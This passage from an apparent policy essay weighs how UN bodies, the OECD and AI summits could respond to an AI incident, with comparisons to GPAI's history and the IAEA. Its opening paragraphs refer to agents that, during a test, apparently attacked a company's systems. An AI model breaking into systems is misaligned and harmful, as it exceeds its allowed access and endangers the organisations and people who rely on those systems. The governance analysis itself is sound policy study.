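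They had more options for bringing governments together. The Secretary-General could bring the matter to the Security Council, though a break-in at one company might not qualify as a threat to peace. The Panel can write a brief on an urgent subject. But the next Global Dialogue is not until May 2027, and none of the four has a standing arrangement for calling governments together within days of an AI incident.

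This is a somewhat unfair test because both companies are based in the United States, so American authorities were the obvious ones to respond. An international organization has little to add when one country can handle the problem. But Hugging Face has users worldwide, and similar agents could as easily have attacked a hospital network in another country. That country's government would then have needed to know whom to call, what the developer knew and whether other systems were in danger.

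The OECD's work on common definitions and a reporting format would help in such a case because governments could at least describe the incident in the same way. The Panel also notes that the EU will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems on its market. That rule might not cover an accident like this one, which happened during a test rather than in a product customers had bought. An international reporting scheme would need to cover systems still under development, which is the requirement developers are likely to resist most.

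### What governments might have built instead

Without the secretariats' expansion, governments might have built something weaker than a well-designed organization with expert staff and the power to inspect, or nothing. Comparing the present arrangement with such an organization may therefore be misleading.

The Global Partnership on AI, for example, began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel. Cihon and colleagues recount that the G7 rejected the plan in 2019 after an American veto, and that the negotiations then moved to the OECD. The partnership never became the authoritative scientific body its founders wanted, but a willing secretariat at the OECD helped the two countries save part of their idea. Without it, they might have given up or gone ahead with a few allies.

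Governments started the AI summits in 2023 outside the four organizations, and quickly produced a joint declaration on catastrophic risk and a scientific report. This is good evidence that governments can act on advanced AI without an established secretariat when enough of them are worried. It also means the secretariats deserve little credit for making the gravest risks an international subject. But the first summit included only 28 countries and the EU. Most other countries would probably still have no regular place to discuss AI if the UN and its agencies had stayed out.

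The OECD's definition of AI probably reduced fragmentation. The EU and the Council of Europe would each have needed a definition anyway, and without the OECD's they could easily have written two that didn't match, leaving companies and courts to deal with the differences.

Weak organizations could also do harm by making governments feel they have dealt with a problem. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central body can block better efforts, and several ineffective bodies might do the same. There is little evidence so far that this has happened with AI. The United States blocked the panel in 2019, when it would have duplicated almost nothing, and in 2026 it voted against a panel with no power over anyone. A government that objects to a scientific panel would surely not have accepted an inspectorate instead.

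That could change after a serious accident, when governments may quickly want an organization with real powers. They might give the job to an existing secretariat because it is available, even if its staff know more about running conferences than about testing models. But a weak organization can also become stronger. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, before they had agreed on what they wanted it to inspect, and according to Roberts and colleagues it gained substantive powers only after they had concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.
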